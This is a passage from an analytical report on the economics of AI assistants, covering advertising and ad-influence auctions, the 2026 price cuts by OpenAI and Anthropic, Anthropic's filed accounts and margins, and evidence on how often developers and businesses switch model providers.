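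| 67% to 85% | Better service without ads | Some ads and lower quality | Lose |
| Top 15% | Best service without ads | The same service at a higher price | Lose |

The top group loses although it never sees an advertisement. The provider has to price its best plan low enough that subscribers don't move to a cheaper one. When advertising makes the middle plans worse, subscribers have less reason to move, so the provider can charge them more. In this illustration, the price for the person who values quality most rises from 0.75 to about 0.79. Users lose about 17% of their total benefit, and the provider gains more than they lose.

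In this version, most of the useful plans with a full ad load also charge a small fee. Ji and colleagues obtain a useful free plan in another version, where one group of users is unwilling to pay. If better answers raise advertising revenue enough, the provider improves that plan until everyone receives the same top-quality service, free and with full advertising. This happens only if advertisers value an improvement in quality more than any user does.

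In the model, the provider also has a reason to keep advertisements that do more harm than they earn. For the user in the middle of the ranking, the last unit of advertising earns the provider 0.04 and does 0.06 of harm. The provider shows it anyway, even though this user pays for the plan, because making the cheap plan worse keeps other people on expensive ones. This motive disappears if everyone has to use the same plan.

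#### Limits on advertising

Ji and colleagues then model a regulator's limit on the ad load. In their main example, the maximum ad load destroys 90% of the quality supplied. The total benefit to users is 0.032 with no limit, 0.042 under a complete ban, and 0.049 with a cap at 78% of that maximum.

Without a limit, advertising makes the cheap plans almost useless, so people on expensive plans have no good alternative. A moderate cap on advertising makes many of the cheap plans more useful, even where the provider responds by lowering quality slightly. The provider then has to offer people on the expensive plans a better deal to keep them there. A much tighter cap removes the revenue that made the lowest-paying users worth serving, and most users in the lower half lose useful service. A ban removes the rest of that service, but it also stops advertising from damaging the middle plans.

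This ranking depends on the model's settings. With those in the table above, a slight limit on advertising makes users worse off in total, because some of those who pay least lose their service. A complete ban makes users better off in total, although it leaves everyone between 25% and 50% in the ranking with nothing useful. A regulator would need to know how much advertising damages answers and decide whose losses matter most.

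#### Cheaper computing

When computing gets cheaper, the provider in the model supplies better answers. It also shows fewer ads on plans with a partial ad load, because ads now detract from a more valuable service. People on plans with a full ad load get better answers but see as many ads as before. More people get ad-free service, and no user is worse off.

Total advertising revenue can still rise, because each remaining advertisement appears with a better answer and so is worth more. In one calculation by Ji and colleagues, halving the cost of supplying quality raises advertising revenue by about 3.6%, although nobody sees more advertising.

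The earlier example gives a similar result for free users. If the cost of serving each one falls from $2 to $1, the best ad load falls from $6 to $5.50. Lower computing costs and thinner margins can both accompany falling prices, but lower costs reduce advertising while thinner margins increase it.

#### What the monopoly model leaves out

In Anderson and Coate's model, the main restraint on advertising is that users can leave for a rival with fewer advertisements. A monopolist does not face that restraint. Ji and colleagues approximate competition by making the provider give some weight to users' benefit as well as its own profit. People on plans with less than a full ad load, including those with no advertising, are still worse off than they would be with a subscription-only provider that gives users the same weight. With the settings in the table, everyone with a useful plan and a full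 ad load gains only if the weight on users' benefit is no more than half the weight on profit. The approximation leaves out rivals that compete by showing fewer advertisements and people who use several assistants.

The main comparison also assumes that the provider could survive on subscriptions alone. If it needed advertising to cover its fixed costs, the alternative to advertising might be no service at all, and Ji and colleagues say this case needs a separate analysis. Their results do show that a provider can have good reason to introduce advertising even without pressure from thin margins.

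### Selling influence over the answer

Advertisers could also pay to affect what an assistant writes. OpenAI has said that advertisements in ChatGPT do not influence its answers, according to Ji and colleagues, but researchers have designed auctions that would sell such influence.

In 2024 Dütting and colleagues proposed an auction in which advertisers bid, token by token, to have their preferred words appear in an answer. Xu and colleagues object that repeated bidding slows the response, and that a model writing promotional text may make false statements about the product. The advertisement is also hard to label when payment affects individual words, because no clear boundary separates it from the rest of the answer.

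In one proposed design, the model first writes an answer without considering advertisers. The platform then inserts labelled advertisements between parts of the answer, without changing the answer or the advertisements. Since advertisers submit their text in advance, the platform can check it for false claims.

Advertisers bid on broad categories such as hotels or airlines, so they never need to see the user's question. The platform estimates how well each category fits each gap in the answer. If a travel company bids $2 for airlines and 50 cents for hotels, and a gap has an 80% chance of suiting airlines and a 20% chance of suiting hotels, the platform values the company's advertisement there at $1.70. Each winner pays the value that other bidders lose because it won, which gives advertisers little reason to misstate how much they value an advertisement. In a test with 100,000 simulated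 advertisers and 100 gaps, the auction took about 1.25 seconds on a laptop.

This design protects the wording of each answer, but the auction does not directly account for the user's interests. It aims to maximize welfare, which Xu and colleagues define as the combined benefit to advertisers and the platform. A provider could also get around this protection over time. If it chose between new versions of its model partly by advertising revenue, it might favour one whose answers mention hotels and flights more often, even though no advertiser had paid to change any particular answer.

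In *LLM Advertisement based on Neuron Auctions*, Yun, Xu and colleagues (2026) propose letting advertisers pay to change a model's internal activity as it writes. They look for neurons, the small computing units that make up a model, whose activity makes it more likely to name a particular brand. The platform then amplifies these neurons. Each advertiser uses a menu of prices to choose how many of them to amplify, and amplifying more makes the brand more prominent in the answer.

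Two safeguards limit the damage. The platform rescales the neurons' overall activity to keep the text from becoming repetitive or incoherent. It also sets prices to maximize advertising revenue plus a weighted score for answer quality, which discourages purchases that make answers noticeably worse. Another language model assigns this score based on whether the answer is helpful, coherent and relevant to the question, so a smooth recommendation for an unnecessarily expensive hotel might still score well.

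The second safeguard also depends on how much weight the platform gives to quality. If that weight were zero, the prices would maximize advertising revenue alone. A provider interested only in profit would base the weight on how much income it loses when answers get worse, and that loss is small if users are locked in or can't tell that an advertiser has influenced the answer.

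## What prices and company accounts show about margins

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic repeatedly cut the prices that developers pay for their models. The cuts could mean that models were becoming interchangeable, but also that they were getting cheaper to run. Telling these explanations apart requires company accounts as well as price lists, and both have gaps.

### The price cuts of 2026

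OpenAI announced its GPT-5.6 range on 26 June, including Sol, for demanding work, and the much smaller Luna. On 30 July the company cut Luna's price by 80%, from $1 to $0.20 per million input tokens and from $6 to $1.20 per million output tokens. At the old price, Luna would have been worse value than V4 Pro, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, according to *OpenAI and Anthropic cut their LLM prices by up to 80%* (Woolf, 2026).

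On 10 August Anthropic made the introductory price of its mid-range model, Claude Sonnet 5, permanent. Eleven days later OpenAI cut GPT-5.6 Sol's input price by a fifth and its output price by a third, initially for three months. On 1 September Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.1, with cached input at a quarter of its predecessor's price. Both companies released cheaper models on 22 September. GPT-6 Sol cost half as much as the discounted GPT-5.6 Sol, and Claude Opus 5.5 cost 20% less than Opus 5 for input and output and 60% less for cached input. GPT-6 Sol performed poorly, and within a week OpenAI released GPT-6.1 Sol, with cached input at half the price.

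The price of cached input, the text a provider has already processed and stored, matters most for agents. These are programs in which a model works through a task in many steps, such as reading files, editing code and running tests. At each step, the model's input includes the whole conversation so far, so it receives the same text repeatedly.

Suppose an agent takes 100 steps, and each step adds 1,500 tokens of new input and 500 of output. At the last step it rereads 198,000 tokens of earlier text. Over the session it rereads 9.9 million tokens, compared with 150,000 tokens of new input and 50,000 of output. On Claude Fable 5, which charged $10 per million tokens for input, $50 for output and $1 for cached input, the session costs $13.90. Rereading accounts for $9.90 of that, and would have cost $99 without caching. On Fable 5.1 the same session costs $6.48, or 53% less, although the input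 and output prices did not change.

Woolf puts the saving from Fable 5.1 higher, at 70% to 75%. A saving that large would require cached text to make up nearly all of the bill. In this example, cached text makes up 98% of the tokens but only 71% of the bill.

The next table applies Woolf's list of prices to the same session, ignoring any charge for storing text in the cache.

| Date in 2026 | Model | Input, per million tokens | Output | Cached input | Example session |
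|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 26 June | GPT-5.6 Sol | $5 | $30 | $0.50 | $7.20 |
| 26 June | GPT-5.6 Luna | $1 | $6 | $0.10 | $1.44 |
| 24 July | Claude Opus 5 | $5 | $25 | $0.50 | $6.95 |
| 30 July | GPT-5.6 Luna, after the cut | $0.20 | $1.20 | $0.02 | $0.29 |
| 21 August | GPT-5.6 Sol, temporary price | $4 | $20 | $0.40 | $5.56 |
| 1 September | Claude Fable 5.1 | $10 | $50 | $0.25 | $6.48 |
| 3 September | GPT-6 Astra | $10 | $50 | $1 | $13.90 |
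| 22 September | GPT-6 Sol | $2 | $10 | $0.20 | $2.78 |
| 22 September | GPT-6 Luna | $0.10 | $0.50 | $0.01 | $0.14 |
| 22 September | Claude Opus 5.5 | $4 | $20 | $0.20 | $3.58 |
| 29 September | GPT-6.1 Sol | $2 | $10 | $0.10 | $1.79 |

In about three months the cost of this session fell by 90% on Luna, 75% on Sol and 48% on Opus. Woolf interprets the sequence as OpenAI and Anthropic reacting to each other. Developers can switch models by changing a setting, and Woolf finds new models hard to tell apart except by impression. Anthropic gave a different reason for its September cut: "Opus 5.5 requires less compute to serve than Opus 5." Both explanations could be true, since competition can force a company to pass on its savings. But GPT-6 Sol's short life suggests that buyers still care about quality, since OpenAI had halved the price and still needed a better model a week later.

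### What businesses actually paid

Ramp, an American company that manages business spending, calculates an effective price from what its customers paid per million tokens. Unlike list prices, this reflects which models customers chose. Roytburg reports that it fell 41%, from $1.15 in March to 68 cents by early September. Ara Kharazian, Ramp's chief economist, attributes the fall to both price cuts and customers moving to cheaper models. Some employers now set a cheaper model as the default for their staff.

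The share of use going to frontier models, the most capable ones available, fell from about 53% in early August to 45% by September. If these are shares of tokens, the shift could have lowered the average price by at most 15%, even if every other model had been free. Yet between 1 August and early September, OpenAI's effective price fell by 38% and Anthropic's by 22%. Unless the shift was much larger within each company, price cuts or something else must account for much of these declines.

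More caching could explain part of the drop, because it lowers the average price even when list prices and models stay the same. The average of 68 cents is far below the price of fresh input on any leading model, so cached text probably already makes up most of the tokens in Ramp's data.

By early September OpenAI's effective price was 48 cents and Anthropic's was 90 cents. Anthropic had charged nearly twice as much all year. If businesses saw the two companies' models as interchangeable and could switch freely, a gap this large should not last. Anthropic's customers may have been paying for better models, doing different kinds of work or finding it hard to leave, but an average price doesn't show which of these reasons apply.

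Vercel, which routes developers' requests to different models, found that total spending rose between April and October even though the average cost per token fell to 43% of its April level. But among Ramp's customers, the top 1% of spenders cut their spending per employee by nearly 10% in August. These top spenders supply about 80% of what OpenAI and Anthropic earn from businesses.

### Small models and flagships

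*Tiered Super-Moore's Law* found a similar split between cheap and expensive models in March 2026, before these cuts. It fitted a steady percentage decline to prices since 2020 and estimated that prices halved every 1.10 years for economy models and every 1.55 years for mid-tier models. The estimate for flagships was 3.59 years, but time explained only 3% of the variation in their prices, so they showed no clear trend.

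The method has a serious weakness because it sorts models by price. It counts a model as a flagship if it costs more than $5 per million input tokens, and as an economy model if it costs less than 50 cents. If a company replaces a $10 model with a better one at $4, the new model is not counted as a flagship, so the flagship trend doesn't reflect the price cut. Claude Opus 5.5 would count as mid-tier, although Woolf considers it better than the $10 Fable 5.1.

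The study doesn't seem to apply its own price limits consistently either. Its curve for mid-tier models starts at about $61, although the tier's upper limit is $5. Its example of a mid-tier price decline starts with GPT-4 at $30, which it lists elsewhere as a flagship model.

The trends also rest on only 60 hand-collected prices, 12 of them for flagships. These are list prices and aren't weighted by usage, so a model that hardly anyone used counts as much as a very popular one. Even for economy models, time explains only 19% of the variation in price.

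The study also places a shift from "technology-driven" to "competition-driven" price cuts in May 2024. It picked that date because the trend changed most then, but tested it as if it had been chosen in advance, which makes the result look more certain than it is. The change in trend also wouldn't show that competition caused it, since costs could have started to fall faster at the same time.

The 2026 prices still fit the broad pattern. Fable 5 in June, Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra all cost $10 for input and $50 for output, while the prices of smaller models collapsed. But a flagship's advantage doesn't last long, so companies have to keep producing new ones to keep charging high prices. Woolf found that GPT-6.1 Sol performed about as well as Astra, which had come out less than four weeks earlier at five times the price.

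### How open-weight models affect prices

Some of the pressure on small models comes from open-weight models, whose developers publish the trained parameters for anyone to download. Any company with suitable computers can sell access to these models, and competition between hosts should keep the price near the cost of serving requests. A provider with a closed model can charge more only to the extent that its model is better or that switching would be expensive or difficult for customers.

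Open-weight models may influence prices without attracting many customers, as Patience (2026) argues in *Patience on AI*. Only 3.6% of the businesses in Ramp's data use open-source or Chinese models. But business customers quoted in The Information's *Open Source, Model Price Cuts Keep AI Costs Under Control* said that open models, along with cheaper releases from Anthropic and OpenAI, had kept their costs down.

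DeepSeek released V4 Flash in April at 14 cents per million tokens for input, 28 cents for output and about a quarter of a cent for cached input. The example session costs 6 cents at those prices. On Luna it cost 23 times as much in June, but only about twice as much by late September. On Opus 5.5 it still costs 57 times as much. DeepSeek's prices seem to limit what OpenAI can charge for its smallest model, but to have much less effect on what Anthropic can charge for a strong one. The low share of businesses using open models is consistent with this, since many businesses may not see open models as close substitutes for what they use now.

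### How a margin can grow while prices fall

The price of the example session fell from $6.95 on Claude Opus 5 to $3.58 on Opus 5.5. Anthropic doesn't publish what such a session costs to serve, so the costs below are invented.

| | Price | Cost of serving | Gross profit | Gross margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 5 | $6.95 | $3.50 | $3.45 | 50% |
| Opus 5.5, if the cost falls to $1.40 | $3.58 | $1.40 | $2.18 | 61% |
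| Opus 5.5, if the cost falls only to $3.00 | $3.58 | $3.00 | $0.58 | 16% |

After the same price cut, the margin is wider in one case and very thin in the other. One of the claim's first two links can also hold without the other. In the second row, the gross margin rises to 61%, but each session contributes $1.27 less toward research, training and staff, so Anthropic would need to sell 58% more sessions to cover the same fixed costs. In the third row, it would need to sell almost six times as many.

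### Anthropic's accounts

Anthropic applied to list its shares in October 2026 and added third-quarter results to its filing on 2 November. The revenue and operating results below come from Rijo's *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (2026) and from subtracting one period's figures from another's. Computing costs come from the half-year total in EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026) and from a profile by the research company Sacra. The profile gives the third-quarter cost and the second-quarter ratio of revenue to computing costs.

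| 2026 | First quarter | Second quarter | Third quarter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $4.7 billion | $11.6 billion | $17.0 billion |
| Computing and infrastructure | $3.4 billion | $5.6 billion | $9.9 billion |
| Operating result | −$1.7 billion | +$1.0 billion | −$0.6 billion |
| Revenue left after all computing | 28% | 52% | 42% |

The much larger net losses in the same filing reveal little about margins. Of the $104 billion net loss for the first nine months, $94.3 billion came mostly from notes that will convert into shares. Strauss and O'Reilly (2026) explain in *Anthropic Needs to Disclose Its Tokenomics Before Its IPO* that those shares rose in value with the company, and that accounting rules treat the increase as a loss although no cash leaves the company.

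Anthropic attributes its third-quarter operating loss mainly to $5 billion of computing bought at short notice, which cost significantly more than capacity under its multi-year contracts, and a $2 billion charge for matching employees' charitable donations with shares. *Anthropic’s quarterly revenue jumps to $17B, losses grow ahead of IPO* (Deutscher, 2026) reports that the company normally books capacity 12 to 18 months ahead, but demand for computing was higher than expected. A shortage of computers is different from the first link of the claim, in which competition among sellers eliminates the margin.

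Price cuts also reduced the margin. Nolan reports that cheaper new models and contract discounts took about $600 million off revenue between the second and third quarters. Anthropic's adjusted operating margin, which excludes share-based pay and the donations, fell from 19% to 15%. Without the price cuts, it would have been about 18%, assuming customers had used the service just as much. Opus 5.5 came out with nine days left in the quarter, so nearly all of the effect of its lower price will appear in later results.

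#### Why there is no clean gross margin

The last row of the table differs from gross margin in two ways. Its computing figure includes training and research as well as serving customers, so gross margin should be higher on that count. The row also leaves out payments to the cloud companies that resell Anthropic's models, which would lower gross margin. More than 40% of Anthropic's revenue comes through the marketplaces of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, and Strauss and O'Reilly note that Anthropic doesn't disclose how much it pays each of them.

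Outside estimates of Anthropic's margins differ widely. Before the public filing, PitchBook (2026) used computing data to estimate a gross margin of about 44% in the second quarter. Palazzolo, in *Why Anthropic's 85% Margin Is a Reality Check for Skeptics*, takes a much higher figure from the filing. If an 85% margin covered all revenue, the cost of serving customers would be at most 15% of revenue. All computing came to 48% of revenue in the second quarter, so less than a third of computing spending could have gone on customers' requests. That may be true of a company that spends heavily on research, but no one can check it from the published accounts.

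Strauss and O'Reilly want AI companies to report how many tokens they process, what they earn and spend per token, and how much of their computing capacity is in use. Oil and gas producers already have to publish comparable figures for what they sell. These figures will be needed more as Anthropic moves from buying computing as a service to leasing equipment, including $161 billion of five-year leases with the chip company Broadcom. Accounting rules spread the cost of leased equipment over time, so reported profit could change even if the cost of serving a customer's request stays the same.

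#### Commitments

By its November filing, Anthropic had committed to spend about $895 billion, nearly all of it on computing and infrastructure over roughly two decades. That total excludes another $150 billion to $175 billion in estimated computing payments, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Discloses $895.4 Billion in Commitments, $16.96 Billion Q3 Revenue* (2026). The Broadcom leases alone come to about $32 billion a year once all the equipment is in place, nearly half of Anthropic's annual revenue at its third-quarter rate. Williams (2026), in *Anthropic's financials are surprisingly strong*, concludes that annual revenue must grow to hundreds of billions of dollars to recoup the spending.

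For now, though, Anthropic is not short of cash. It had $146.6 billion available at the end of September, including a credit line. Over nine months it earned $2.4 billion in interest, more than its operating loss of $1.3 billion. Older research on supermarkets found that firms squeezed their customers when they struggled to raise money, and Anthropic doesn't yet look like one of those firms. It could come under the same pressure quite quickly if its revenue stops growing before the bills for its new capacity arrive.

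### OpenAI and the other providers

The evidence on OpenAI is more limited. Sevilla and colleagues estimate that OpenAI had a 30% gross margin in the last months of 2025, which suggests that it didn't lose money on serving customers as a whole. But staff, marketing and administration used up that margin, so sales left nothing to pay for research.

OpenAI has also filed for a share offering, but confidentially, so its 2026 accounts are not yet public. Its annualized run rate, which scales recent revenue up to a full year, was closer to $50 billion than to the $70 billion widely reported before, according to Patience. That is still roughly three times the pace implied by Sevilla and colleagues' revenue estimate for late 2025. A run rate excludes costs, so it does not show whether margins improved or worsened as revenue grew.

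Anthropic's margins are hard to compare with OpenAI's because the two companies record sales through cloud partners differently. Anthropic counts the full price as revenue, while OpenAI counts only its own share, according to Futurum Group's *Anthropic Files For IPO, Looking to Beat OpenAI to the Punch* (2026). Suppose a customer pays $100 through a partner that keeps $20, and the request costs $40 to serve. Either company would make $40, but OpenAI's margin would be 50%, while Anthropic's would be 40% if it counts the partner's fee as a direct cost and 60% if it counts the fee as marketing.

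Google and Meta can pay for AI out of their other businesses, and neither publishes a margin for its assistant. In October Meta released a leading closed model, Muse Wonder, and then gave away the parameters of another, Muse Spark Open. Patience notes that Meta makes no money directly from either model. A company in that position can put pressure on its rivals' prices without needing a margin on its own AI.

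Very low prices could mean that Chinese providers have low costs or that they accept losses. Roytburg reports that DeepSeek, Tencent and Alibaba are fighting a price war, but price lists don't show which of them are losing money. DeepSeek charged 55 cents for its R1 model when OpenAI charged $15 for o1. *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* argues that this gap proved o1's price reflected market power rather than cost, but the paper has no data on what either model cost to run. DeepSeek could have had a more efficient model or sold it below cost.

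### Where margins are thin

Margins are probably thinnest on small models for routine work, where closed providers now charge not much more than DeepSeek. The claim that margins are thin is most convincing there. It is weak for the best models, whose list prices held up through the summer. Businesses also kept paying Anthropic nearly twice OpenAI's effective price, and Anthropic still had 42% of its third-quarter revenue left after paying for all its computing, including computing for research.

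After all other expenses, Anthropic roughly broke even, while OpenAI's sales in late 2025 probably didn't cover its research. These results support the second link, but low token prices don't seem to be the main reason for them. Both companies spend heavily on developing new models, and Anthropic paid extra for computing power because it was short of it. The pressure on their finances depends at least as much on how far in advance they spend as on how much competition has cut their prices.

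No provider discloses its margin on a particular model or subscription plan, or the cost of serving its free users. Those figures would show whether a company has most to gain from advertising to free users or from keeping either its subscribers or the businesses that pay by the token.

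## Whether customers actually switch

Records of what customers did when a better or cheaper model appeared can help show whether businesses paid more for Anthropic's models because they preferred them or because they found it hard to switch. These records are good on software developers, patchy on large businesses and poor on consumers.

### Developers

Much of the evidence on developers comes from OpenRouter, a marketplace that gives their programs access to hundreds of models. A developer there can switch models by editing one line of text. In *Demand for LLMs*, Fradkin (2025) collected daily usage figures for 249 models between January and April 2025 and looked at what happened around the release of three of them: Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

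Developers took up each new model quickly, and its use levelled off within a few weeks. Only Claude 3.7 Sonnet visibly reduced use of an older model, its predecessor Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Use of competing models from OpenAI, DeepSeek and Meta barely changed. Use of the two Gemini models grew without an obvious fall in the use of others, which suggests that developers found new uses for them.

Fradkin also found that two coding apps and two chat apps each used a mix of models. The apps were multi-homing, but their users may not have been, since an app can offer five models to people who each stick to one.

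Demand for some models persisted despite strong competition. Claude 3.7 Sonnet was the most popular model in both coding apps, although it cost $3 per million input tokens, compared with $1.25 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, and scored 60% on a coding benchmark, compared with Gemini's 73%. Fradkin could not tell whether Claude had strengths that the benchmark missed, whether developers trusted the brand, or whether their tools worked better with it. The data excluded ChatGPT and other apps that people use directly, along with the popular coding tool Cursor, and could not show how demand responds to price.

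*The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues, 2025) extended the OpenRouter data to December 2025. The ten leading models then accounted for about 60% of use, and none of them had been on the market in February. The paper also measured the effect of price by comparing companies that host the same open-weight model. A host that raised its price by 10% lost only about 10% of its use in the short run. Since the models were identical, nearly all buyers who cared only about price should have left. Some who stayed may have valued the host's reliability or data policy, and others may not have noticed the increase.

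The most recent data, which cover a longer period, show leading models losing most of their revenue share to competitors, whereas in Fradkin's data Claude 3.7 Sonnet mostly replaced an older Claude. Zhang, Zhang and Xu (2026), in *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital*, followed OpenRouter until October 2026. A typical leading model lost half its share of revenue within 12 weeks of its launch period, and had about 4% of that share left a year later. Newer models from rival companies took around four fifths of what it lost, and the developer's own newer models took between a tenth and a third, depending on the method.

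A model's share can fall without its existing customers leaving. Spending on OpenRouter grew about twelvefold during a typical leading model's first year. Among models still on sale at the end of that year, the median one had lost only 8% of its revenue. So much of the change in share could have come from new work going to new models while old work stayed where it was. Zhang and colleagues studied 277 apps and found that older models lost share within the apps, rather than because the apps that used them shrank. But apps add new work too, so this doesn't show whether they moved their old work.

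Turnover also depends on the type of work. Leading models lost half their share of programming in nine weeks and half their share of role-play in 29, but their share of translation did not measurably fall. Zhang and colleagues suggest that this is partly because switching has a fixed cost, since a developer has to test a new model on their own work and adapt their software. Suppose this costs $20,000 and the new model cuts the bill by 20%. A developer who spends $1 million a month recovers the cost in about three days, while one who spends $1,000 a month needs more than eight years. Small customers may therefore be harder to win over than large ones, although a small project should also cost less to test.

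Over a longer period, large price gaps seem to lead developers to switch models. According to *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026), closed models handled about 80% of OpenRouter's tokens in mid-2025, at an average price of $1.86 per million tokens, compared with $0.23 for open models. By July 2026, closed models from the four leading American companies handled 23%. The second figure leaves out other companies' closed models, so the two are not strictly comparable. Still, a drop this large is hard to reconcile with strong lock-in.

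OpenRouter's customers chose a service that makes switching easy, so they probably switch more than most. Demirer and colleagues also had data from Microsoft's Azure cloud, whose customers are likely to include more established companies. The share of Azure customers using more than one model in a month rose from about 25% in mid-2023 to 50% in mid-2025. But most companies using several models still put over 90% of their use on one. Only OpenAI's models were widely used on Azure at the time, so many of these companies were probably using several OpenAI models.

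### Businesses

In autumn 2026 OpenAI used discounts to win work from several of Anthropic's large customers. The Information's *Anthropic’s Margin is OpenAI’s Opportunity* describes the change at Rippling, an HR software company. In May Anthropic's models handled 57% of Rippling engineers' coding work and OpenAI's handled 16%, but by late October OpenAI's share had risen to 52%. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, summarizes this case and several others.

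| Customer | What OpenAI offered | What the customer did |
|---|---|---|
| Rippling | Lower prices | Reduced Anthropic's share of coding work from 57% to 18% |
| Replit, a coding platform | More than 30% off, in a contract worth over $100 million a year | Moved most of its AI spending to OpenAI |
| Atomicwork, which automates IT support | Free credits | Raised spending on OpenAI's coding tool from almost nothing to nearly $300,000 a year, but still expected to spend about $2 million on Anthropic's |
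| An American bank | Twice as many ChatGPT accounts for the same annual fee | Expanded its use of ChatGPT after starting to move some work to Claude |

Replit needed hours to change its code and a few days to adjust its products, less time than it had spent negotiating its earlier contract with Anthropic. It already had some experience with OpenAI's models. In August it had chosen the small model Luna for a free version of its service, partly because of Luna's 80% price cut, as Forlini (2026) reported in *Replit taps OpenAI's low-cost Luna model for new 'Free Mode'*. Rippling's engineers had also used both companies' models before the shift. Using more than one supplier (multi-homing) probably made both moves easier.

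Competition can help a customer who never switches, and records of switching would miss that benefit. The bank paid about $40,000 a year for 250 ChatGPT accounts, or roughly $13 a month each. After it began trying Claude, OpenAI gave it 500 accounts for the same money, which brought the price below $7 a month each.

Some discounts may make it harder for customers to leave later. *OpenAI降价抢单成效显著* (2026), from the Chinese financial site 新浪财经, reports that OpenAI offered the training company DataCamp 40% off the models it uses in its products, on condition that it also used OpenAI's coding tool, Codex, instead of rivals such as Claude Code. The article says some company founders received 20% to 30% off list prices, but mentions no similar condition for them. Staff who learn Codex and build their routines around it will have more to lose by switching, so the DataCamp offer resembles the early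 discount in the economists' two-period example. But OpenAI was also preparing to sell shares, so it may have offered the discount to bring in revenue quickly.

These cases come from reporting on OpenAI's success, so they don't show how often customers switch. Ramp's broader data on company spending also suggest that neither provider has a secure lead. In April, Anthropic passed OpenAI in number of business customers for the first time, according to Axios' *Anthropic faces AI spending backlash before IPO*. By late October, Parekh writes, Ramp's data showed the two companies nearly tied.

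#### Committed-spending contracts

Parekh (2026), in an earlier *AI* post, describes how contracts with a minimum spend work:

1. The customer commits to spending a set amount, often millions of dollars a year, and gets about 15% off list prices.
2. Its discounted bills count toward that amount.
3. Once it has spent the full amount, known as the cap, its price depends on the provider. Anthropic ends the discount immediately, so the customer has to sign a new agreement or pay more. OpenAI keeps the discount for the rest of the calendar month and one month after that. Amazon, Microsoft and Google usually keep it until the contract ends.

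Losing a 15% discount raises the price by about 18%, because the customer pays a dollar for what used to cost 85 cents. Suppose a company commits to $9 million for a year but spends it in nine months. At the same level of use, the last three months would cost $3 million with the discount and $3.53 million at list prices. The company would pay the extra $530,000 under Anthropic's terms unless it signed a new agreement, and about $350,000 extra under OpenAI's terms if it reached the cap at the end of a month.

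Before reaching the cap, a committed customer saves little by moving work to a rival, even one that charges 30% less, because it owes the money anyway. Once it reaches the cap, it no longer has this reason to stay, and Anthropic's price goes up at the same time. Replit left after Anthropic refused to extend an earlier discount unless Replit committed to spend more. CodeRabbit, a code-review service that spends tens of millions of dollars a year on AI, replaced Anthropic with OpenAI as its main supplier within six months.

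The two companies' terms do not fit the idea that thin margins lead providers to impose stricter terms on customers. OpenAI had projected computing costs well above its revenue for the year, yet it offered the larger discounts. Anthropic's terms are stricter, though it told at least one partner that its gross margin on existing models was about 75%. Parekh attributes Anthropic's stricter terms to strong demand, a shortage of computing and the wish to protect margins before a share sale.

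#### Net revenue retention

Investors often judge customer loyalty by net revenue retention, which is what a group of customers spends now divided by what the same group spent in an earlier period, usually a year ago. Customers who have left stay in the calculation with zero spending, and new customers are left out. Anthropic's figure is about 900%, so the group as a whole now spends about nine times as much.

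Net revenue retention can be high even when many customers leave. Suppose ten customers each spent $100 last year. If six have left and the other four now spend $2,250 each, the total has risen from $1,000 to $9,000, so net revenue retention is 900%.

It can also hide customers who give most of their new work to a rival. Anthropic's share of coding work at Rippling fell by about two thirds. If Rippling's total use of AI had grown tenfold over the same period, its use of Anthropic's models would still have roughly tripled.

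Anthropic's net revenue retention therefore shows that its existing customers use far more AI than before, but not that they would find it hard to leave. New models seem to drive much of the growth. More than 80% of Anthropic's revenue comes from models no more than six months old, according to *Anthropic’s S-1 in seven charts* (Azhar, 2026). Net revenue retention also cannot show whether customers turned down a better offer from a rival. It would be more useful to know how many customers left and what share of each remaining customer's AI spending goes to Anthropic.

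### What makes an agent hard to move

A company that builds an agent writes instructions for it, corrects them when the model misapplies them, and collects tests based on past mistakes. This work gradually fits the agent to one model. A different model may need different instructions, and the company won't know until it reruns its tests.

Agents also need connections to tools such as email and databases. The Model Context Protocol, a shared standard, lets a company reuse these connections with another model. But *Token Economics for LLM Agents* (2026) points out that the software around the model can still tie logins, model choice and the user interface to one provider.

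The same paper argues that cached text can help a provider keep customers, because customers lose it when they switch. Replacing it appears to cost very little. By the last step of the 100-step coding session in the previous section, the agent had built up 198,000 tokens of earlier text, and sending all of it to GPT-6.1 Sol as new input would cost about 40 cents. Losing stored information that another provider's software cannot read would matter more.

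Security approval for a new provider can take longer than changing the code. Before an agent reads source code or customer records, a careful company checks where the data will go, who can see it and what the agent can change. It has to repeat these checks for each new provider. A company that already uses two providers has done the checks for both, which is a practical reason to keep the second.

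Subscription rules can create another switching cost. In April 2026 Anthropic stopped heavy users of other companies' agents from running them on flat-rate Claude subscriptions. Running ten of the coding sessions above each working day on Claude Opus 5.5, at $3.58 each, would cost about $790 a month at metered prices. If a $200 monthly subscription covered the same work only in Anthropic's own software, using an independent tool would cost an extra $590 a month. Independent tools often let people choose between models, so a rule like this discourages use of the software that would make leaving easiest.

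Another, simpler explanation is that heavy users may cost more to serve than they pay. If so, this case is one of the closer matches to the claim that thin margins lead to lock-in, because a provider that loses money on some subscribers restricts what they can do, which makes them more dependent on its own products. Without figures for the cost of serving these users, it is hard to say how much any losses mattered.

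So far, the work of moving an agent does not seem to hold back experienced developers. In the coding apps that Zhang and colleagues studied, a leading new model typically became one of the ten most-used models the week it reached OpenRouter. A company with few engineers and a long approval process could well take much longer to switch.

### Consumers

None of these studies covers people who use ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini directly, and developers are a poor guide to their behaviour. Developers choose a particular model, while most consumers probably accept the provider's default. When OpenAI changes the default in ChatGPT, those consumers switch models without leaving OpenAI, so rapid turnover among models is very little evidence of how loyal consumers are to a provider.

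Consumers have no software to rewrite, and they can open a second account for free. The main thing they could lose by switching is what their assistant has stored about them. But counting the people who have more than one assistant can overstate how ready they are to leave. In the Azure data, half the companies used several models, but most of those relied almost entirely on one. A survey would need to ask how people divide their use, and whether they pay for a second assistant or only try it occasionally.

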